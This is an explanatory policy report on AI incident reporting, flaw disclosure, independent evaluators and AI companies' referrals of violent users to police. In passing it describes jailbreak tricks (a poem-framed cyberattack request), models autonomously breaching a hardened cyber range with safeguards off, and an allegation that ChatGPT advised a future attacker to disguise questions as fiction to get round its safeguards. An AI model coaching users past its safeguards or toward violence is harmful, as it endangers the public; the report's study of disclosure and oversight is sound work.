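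*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The indicator combines the two, so the number with a working channel for near misses could be smaller.

### The case for narrow duties and the case for wide ones

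Supporters of narrow duties worry that broader ones would bury the few reports that matter. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The CyberTipline shows that companies can over-report when they face a fine for staying silent and no penalty for reporting too much. AI agents could quickly create the same problem if every unsanctioned action required its own report, since a single episode with 700 attacking agents could fill the queue.

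The worry is reasonable for a rule like that, but it is a weak objection to a modest widening. Very few companies train models above California's threshold, and the law did not cover the most serious publicly known attack of the year, so there is little risk of too many reports. Officials will still need a way to sort the reports they receive. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count triage among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

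A second argument for restraint is that AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) therefore favors starting with mandatory transparency. This argument supports keeping reporting duties light more than it supports limiting which events companies must report. Arnold and Llerena accept that the state laws require little, but conclude that reporting should cover more events, since companies can reasonably report many more if each report takes an hour to write. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

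Broad reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that must report whatever its risk assessments reveal may run fewer assessments, much as an email provider that never scans for abuse images has less to report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this, and suggest minimum requirements for assessments, along with anonymised and aggregated reports. Keeping reports secret is a harder problem. Any foreign intelligence service would want a state office's file of unfixed cryptographic weaknesses, so reports on capabilities should go to a recipient that can protect them.

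The main argument for wide reporting duties is that narrow ones produce little new information. A government would learn that an AI system had killed 50 people even if the company did not report it. SB 53's deception category could provide earlier warning, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it is circular. A company must establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, yet reports are meant to help the state find out whether either is present. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even without harm, and unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards.

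They also want more attention to unreleased models. California's legislators found that incident reporting helps to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts" (Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025)). But the attack on Hugging Face happened before deployment, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Although SB 53 covers internal use, its harm requirements exclude most laboratory incidents.

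Opinion in California has moved towards wider reporting duties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his broader 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 strengthened. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The recommendations are not yet law, and the announcement does not specify which additional incidents companies would have to report. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems would have covered the Hugging Face attack, whether or not the models were judged deceptive, but not the cryptographic discoveries,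 which involved no break-in.

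## Outside experts who report flaws and dangerous capabilities in AI models

The law did not clearly require AI companies to report the attack on Hugging Face or the weaknesses their models found in cryptography. Such warnings may have to come from people with no duty to give them, such as a researcher who discovers a flaw or an employee who sees an alarming test result. The EU already gives outside experts priority when they report illegal posts, and it could arguably give AI experts the same status.

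The trusted-flagger system in Article 22 of the Digital Services Act is not suited to reporting flaws in AI models. It covers illegal content on platforms that spread users' posts to the public, whereas a chatbot answers one person in private. Flaws in models also usually involve no illegal content to report. If a model will help plan a cyberattack when someone phrases the request as a poem, the flaw has no web address and the company cannot fix it by deleting a post. Developers are also under less pressure to act, because they do not risk losing protection from liability when they ignore a report, as platforms do.

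A trusted flagger for AI would therefore need a new legal status, and whoever receives its reports would need some obligation to respond. The candidates for that status are independent researchers, government and private evaluators, incident databases and the AI companies' own staff.

### Independent researchers

An independent researcher usually sees only what a customer sees, but that can be enough to find a serious flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample report about someone who reconstructed the final layer of two OpenAI models using only the ordinary paid service. However, the researcher cannot see the cause of a flaw. For example, a user may be able to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice without knowing whether the training data or a hidden instruction caused it.

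Researchers can report flaws and dangerous capabilities to the developer, a cybersecurity body, an incident database or the press. Many simply use social media to post their tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Generally nobody has to answer the researchers, even if they use California's public reporting portal.

Software companies have dealt with outside researchers for decades through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a vulnerability privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed adapting this to AI. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including those unrelated to security, and would promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Shared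 infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which safety researchers may need to make, so an honest tester can lose an account or face a legal threat. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. California's legislators included whistleblower protection in SB 53 but left out the safe harbour, so researchers there still depend largely on what each company promises.

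A company cannot waive the criminal law, however generous its promises to researchers. A researcher who checks whether an image generator will produce child abuse material may commit a crime if it does, and attaching the image to a report could be another.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing or proposed reporting schemes from AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a way to make a flaw public, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. Only one gave guidance on child abuse material. The forms varied greatly in length.

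| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI form | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
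| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A short form encourages people to report but may not collect the information the recipient needs. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Only two forms ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider that essential for deciding which reports to handle first.

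The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher who finds a trick that works on five companies' models may therefore have to fill in a separate form for each company. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that these forms existed.

FLARE-AI, which the same team built, is meant to replace those five forms with one. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting an accident isn't asked about attackers. If the flaw involves child abuse material, the system stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Only six fields are required.

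The reporter can just download the finished report, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it straight into their own systems. By default, the system stores nothing centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

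Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 to design the FLARE-AI form. Some were security researchers, who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They objected to ambiguous terms and asked for an "unknown" option and a way to describe each uploaded file, and the team changed the form in response. The sessions helped find faults in the form, but they did not compare it with existing forms or measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team leaves those questions for later research.

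FLARE-AI helps people work out where to send a report much more than it helps them get a response. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but receiving one does not oblige them to reply or fix anything. The system also does not format reports for regulators such as the European AI Office.

### AI-written bug reports and curl

Making reports easier to send also makes it easier to send bad ones. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, learned this when people began using AI to write reports of security flaws. Curl paid rewards for genuine vulnerabilities from 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026) that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. Many of the bad reports were long and confidently written,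 and volunteers had to read each one in case it was right.

A person may spend two minutes having a chatbot write a vulnerability report. Suppose volunteers need three hours to check each report they receive. If 15% of reports are genuine, volunteers spend an average of 20 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability they find. If only 5% are genuine, they spend 60 hours.

Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 but continued to accept reports. Stenberg hoped that without the money, people would have less reason to send reports they had not checked. With the CyberTipline, the threat of a fine, rather than the promise of a reward, encourages companies to report too much, but the effect on the recipient is similar.

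A ban on AI-assisted reports would have been a mistake. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code and sent the project a long list of possible faults, which led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026, better models had improved the reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was seeing far fewer worthless reports and many more good ones, but he was still spending hours a day on them.

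AI developers have much larger staffs than curl, but they could face the same difficulty. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Giving priority to people with a good record would also help. For example, developers should probably read Rogers's next list before a stranger's, whether or not either person used AI.

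### Government evaluators

Government evaluators can test models in ways that ordinary researchers cannot. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, so it can measure what a model is able to do as well as what it does with the safeguards on.

On 1 December 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models practise attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

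The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. But the older model's failure suggests the range was not trivial, and both newer models did original security research to get through it.

As with the cryptographic weaknesses, no American state law required anyone to report this finding. The public learned of it because the institute chose to publish it. The institute can also tell the developer and the British government, but it cannot order a company to fix or withdraw a model, and OpenAI had no legal duty to respond. Independence matters more when an evaluator disagrees with the company, and here the institute said its result supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had already given both models.

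### Private evaluators

One such disagreement became public in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Such automation could speed up the development of more powerful AI so much that people can't manage the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

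No outsider with ordinary access could have reached that judgement, because METR relied on a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The public could not check much of it either. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether the findings depended on it. This is a reasonable compromise for trade secrets, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see.

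METR has some claim to that trust. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it depends on companies to grant it access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected an earlier pilot. METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, but it stood by its conclusions.

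Evaluators can reasonably leave a weak and irrelevant claim out of a report, but those who need the company's goodwill may be slightly quicker to judge a claim weak when it is unflattering. NCMEC has a similar problem because it relies on platforms to scan voluntarily. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, since a company could not respond to criticism by refusing the next assessment.

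For now, outside experts' access depends on agreements with AI companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

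Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo's team instead has "scoped rules of access". An evaluator confined to agreed topics is less likely to find, and therefore report, a problem that nobody anticipated. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

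Private evaluators can also talk to officials. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a California cybersecurity task force and gives technical help to the European AI Office. What it may tell them about a particular company presumably depends on its agreement with that company. None of the three has a general duty to act on the information it receives.

### Incident databases

Incident databases cover the widest range of AI companies but have the least access to them. They collect news stories and public submissions, which can show that the same failure keeps recurring. But they rarely learn of a flaw or near miss inside a laboratory unless someone leaks it, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

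Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of the main databases as of May 2024. The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and the AIAAIC Repository held 905. Anyone could submit an incident to either, and reviewers checked submissions before publishing them, but neither offered an incentive to report. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Nearly half of those in the AIAAIC Repository concerned the United States alone.

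These figures are old and the databases have grown since, but the figures still suggest that the contents depend heavily on who has time to submit reports and which newspapers those people read. The AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports, which may increase the number of reports without broadening the range of people who send them.

Neither database's operators can require a developer to respond to an entry. A researcher can use the entries to show that a new failure resembles 20 earlier ones, but trusted flagger status would add little, because most of the information in the databases is already public.

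### Company staff and the law on whistleblowing

Employees can see almost everything that outsiders have to negotiate access to, including unreleased models, failed tests and arguments about whether to release a product. They are also the only candidates whose reports the law requires someone to answer, at least in some cases.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made the report each month what the investigation has found and what has been done. That is much more than some platforms give trusted flaggers. The protection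 does not cover every engineer who notices a problem, and journalists and private evaluators are not listed as permitted recipients of reports.

In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since November 2025, the AI Office has also run a secure channel that accepts anonymous reports. These rules protect people who report suspected breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a dangerous capability at a company that has followed the rules has less legal protection.

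### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and their case shows how unclear the rules on speaking to outsiders can be. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute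 over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

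Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking a story about the company's Astra model to the press.

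Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true. If OpenAI thought he had told METR something he should not have, it could call that a breach of information policy, and he could call it a dismissal for talking to METR. Outsiders cannot judge whether he broke a rule without seeing the rule and the messages. Wang's account does not involve METR, so it would be wrong to describe the whole episode as punishment for contact with an evaluator.

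Employees who see a colleague dismissed over conversations with an outside evaluator may tell evaluators less, whether or not the colleague broke a rule. California's law might not help, because it does not protect disclosures to private evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which is a sensible request whatever the reason for the dismissals.

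They also feared that the company would use the affair to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The protocols for those assessments cover discussions with employees and dispute resolution, so the company has at least begun to write down some of the rules.

### Qualified alerts under the EU's AI Act

The closest existing equivalent to a trusted flagger for AI models is the EU's scientific panel, a group of experts whom the European Commission appoints to advise its AI Office. The experts must be independent of AI providers. Article 90 of the AI Act allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model.

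The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel does not have to wait for harm or prove that it will occur.

In an alert, the panel must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain why it is concerned. It can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. For the British cyber range, the panel could cite the institute's results, explain how the test conditions differed from a real network, and argue that the remaining risk to European companies was serious.

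The Commission may then investigate, after informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can demand documents from the provider and can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds grounds to act, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

An alert resembles a trusted flagger's notice in that a public authority chooses the experts and the recipient decides what to do. But the alert goes to a regulator with power over the company, whereas the notice goes to the company. The alert also has no explicit right to priority. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers, so it could decline to act on even a well-argued alert.

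The panel's members also lack standing access to companies' systems, although they can ask the Commission to request information for them. An independent researcher or a METR employee cannot send a qualified alert and would have to persuade the panel to send one. This helps filter out the sort of reports that overwhelmed curl, but it adds some delay.

No qualified alert seems to have become public so far. This is weak evidence of how well the mechanism works, because the Act does not require the panel or the Commission to publish alerts, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The first alerts may be most useful for models that the AI Office is not already watching. The office would know without an alert that OpenAI's best model is powerful, but it could easily miss a smaller, publicly downloadable model that was trained with less computing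 power than the Act's threshold and is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks.

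## When AI companies report their users to the police

AI companies can warn the police about a dangerous user, much as the EU's scientific panel can warn a regulator about a dangerous model. Company staff read some customers' conversations and decide which to pass on. Governments began to scrutinize those decisions in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

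On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The best source for what OpenAI knew is a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In it, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirms that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported that account to the police.

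According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the account had not met the threshold for a referral. O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement among staff.

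The magazine Mother Jones made a more serious allegation, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). The magazine reported that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, OpenAI had a faulty model as well as a dangerous user, and calling the police would have dealt only with the user.

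### A looser threshold

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI had disclosed its practice of reporting users to the police. Al-Sibai quotes the company's blog post, which said that a small team trained on its usage policies reviewed threatening conversations. If the team found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer" the case to the police. By April 2026, the company had made a firmer promise. *Our commitment to community safety* says that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

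The larger change is that reviewers applying the test no longer require a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time. Someone who writes for days about shooting people at a school, but never names the school or a date, might now meet the test, though they might not have before.

O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. That is easy to conclude after a massacre, and knowing how many other accounts from that month would also qualify would be more informative. O'Leary also says the company began refining its criteria with experts "several months" before the letter, which would be before the shooting. Either OpenAI never rechecked the accounts it had closed under the old rules, or it loosened the criteria again after the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck its recent bans, which is far less work than searching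 all its conversations again.

The letter also promised direct contacts between OpenAI and Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the automated system flags violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account, according to a CBS News story cited in OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*.

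People who threaten only themselves are treated differently. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not automatically refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Much then depends on how the chatbot responds. Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother, is suing OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. She alleges that ChatGPT first told her daughter to seek help but later echoed the daughter's opposition to helplines, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

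### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or a little over two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement did not include the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals are rising.

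OpenAI reports far more users for child exploitation than for violence. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. The law requires those reports whether or not a child is in immediate danger, whereas OpenAI refers violent users by choice and only when it thinks the danger is imminent. Governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for data in the same period. OpenAI now seems to contact the police about emergencies much more often than they contact it.

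The announcement linked to two news stories to support its claim about violent plots. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The other story concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Brazilian referral may well have protected a child, but two cases out of 200 show only that some referrals lead to action by the authorities.

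Anthropic also reports users to the police. In another Florida case, its software flagged a woman's conversations with Claude about "shooting up" a sheriff's office. An employee read them, and the company decided the threat was credible and told the local police. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious crime in Florida. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary". A court may have to decide whether a message can count as a threat if its writer thought nobody would read it.

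The case shows the outline of Anthropic's process, which resembles OpenAI's. It does not show whether a credible threat must also be imminent before Anthropic refers a user to the police, or how many users the company refers.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figure would be how often police who looked into a referral thought the person was dangerous. OpenAI can publish that only if the police tell it, and police seldom tell companies the outcome of a CyberTipline report.

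OpenAI has also added options short of calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. When a 15-year-old writes alarming things, it is often better to alert a parent first rather than the police, unless the parent is part of the problem.

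### Permission in America, a duty in Europe

American law allows, but does not require, companies to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids communication services from giving the government their customers' data. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the Act makes an exception if a company believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception. OpenAI therefore broke no Canadian law by not reporting the account, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States.

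The American exception also limits how far a company can lower its threshold for reporting. If the Act covers chatbots, as Van Dort assumes, a company could break it by giving police a conversation that suggests a vague danger sometime next year. This may be part of the reason OpenAI requires an imminent risk. Congress would probably have to widen the exception before companies could safely report slower threats, such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, where the attack came eight months after the ban.

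Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The European Commission lists murder, bodily injury, incitement to terrorism, child abuse and human trafficking among the offences covered. The crime need not be imminent, although the Commission says prompt notification is especially important when it is. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, and several days of messages about gun violence might have met it.

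The national regulators who make up the European Board for Digital Services adopted good practices for Article 18 on 25 September 2026. The practices cover what it means for a company to be aware of a crime, which signs should make it suspicious, and how to send information to the police. The Commission's announcement does not mention chatbots, and it is uncertain whether Article 18 applies to them as hosting services. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that saves past conversations does this with the user's messages, but it mainly generates new text. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of what it does, though not necessarily private chats. Until a court decides, an AI company that learns of a likely murder in Europe would be unwise to assume that Article 18 does not apply to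 its chatbot.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would regulate chatbots as well as social media but would not require companies to report threats to the police.

If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm, or kill or seriously injure someone else, the bill would instead require the chatbot service to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

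Companies would also have to publish digital safety plans. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a plan must describe any protocol for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury and include data on how often the company alerts them. That would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's October announcement. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The maximum administrative penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

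If the bill had been law in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to refer the attacker to a crisis service if she expressed an intention to kill. OpenAI would still not have had to call the police. If she presented her questions as fiction, as Mother Jones reported, the company could have argued that she had expressed no such intention.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" her province had asked for (B.C. Government (2026)). The new regulator's guidance might give her much of what she wants, but companies could depart from guidance more easily than from a statute. Sharma has since asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough.

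The bill is still in committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December, the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so a duty to report is unlikely to be added to the bill without its support. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. Even if the bill passes soon, the government expects to need 18 months to set up the regulator.

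### Can a company recognise a dangerous user?

A legal duty to report threats would make sense if companies can recognise dangerous users, the police can do something useful with the reports, and those users won't go elsewhere.

The Tumbler Ridge case partly supports the idea that companies can recognise danger. OpenAI's software flagged the right account from among hundreds of millions of users, and if the Journal is right, some of the employees who read the messages were worried enough to want the police involved. The failure came afterwards, when managers had to decide what the messages meant.

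But the case was chosen because of its outcome. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other people wrote similar things that month and hurt no one. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people, and reviewers who have only the conversation may not be able to tell someone writing fiction from someone planning an attack. OpenAI could test this by giving outside experts a random sample of accounts it had banned for violence, mixed with the few whose owners later attacked someone, and seeing whether the experts could pick those out. With so few attackers the result would be imprecise, but it would at least show how many innocent people OpenAI would report to the police at a given threshold.

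Threats are harder to recognize in long conversations. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safety features were less reliable in such conversations. The farmer in Brazil is accused of discussing his plans over two months, and a reviewer who sees only the latest page of such an exchange could badly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### What the police can do with a report

The police can act quickly when a report identifies the person and the plan, as the arrests in Florida and Brazil show. They can do less with a report like the one OpenAI might have sent in June 2025. If the user had not committed a crime, officers could have visited her, asked her family about guns, or put her in touch with mental health services. Any of these might have prevented the shooting, but nobody can know, because the attack was still eight months away.

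A reporting threshold of imminent risk suits emergencies that police can interrupt. A team that includes a psychologist and the person's school would be more useful than the police for someone who might become violent over the following year. A legal duty to send every report to the police would give them many cases that others could handle better.

Reports must also reach the right police force. OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police only after the shooting. The Brazilian case passed through the FBI and a ministry before anyone made an arrest. That indirect route could take too long to prevent a death if the user planned to act the same evening. A small country's police may have no contact at an American AI company.

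The content of a report matters as much as its route. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his client's queries but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an investigator cannot tell whether a violent sentence was the user's own idea, an answer to a question or part of a story that the chatbot had started. The replies might also embarrass the company if the chatbot encouraged the user. Any duty to report should therefore cover both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

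### Users who go elsewhere

The Tumbler Ridge attacker got past OpenAI's ban with a second account. Another user might switch to a different company's chatbot, or run a downloaded model on a home computer, where no company can see the conversation. A reporting duty that applied only to the largest companies would push such people towards services that watch them less.

Not everyone is so careful. The woman in Florida used Claude as a diary, apparently unaware that Anthropic's staff could read it. Offenders still upload abuse images to services that openly scan for them. A duty to report would probably catch impulsive and careless people more often than methodical planners, but it would still be useful because careless people also kill.

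Banning a user without telling anyone may be the worst choice in a serious case, because the company can no longer see what the person is doing and the person learns to be more discreet. If a company closes an account over an alarming conversation about violence but doesn't refer the case to the police, it should at least record why, so that somebody can check the decision later.

### Privacy, frightened users and too many reports

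In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, written two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026) warned the Canadian government against starting with a duty to report. They argue that this duty would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also argue that reporting is a last resort, and that better design might have stopped the danger from developing. They wanted a regulator to examine companies' thresholds and safeguards instead, and Bill C-34 largely follows that approach.

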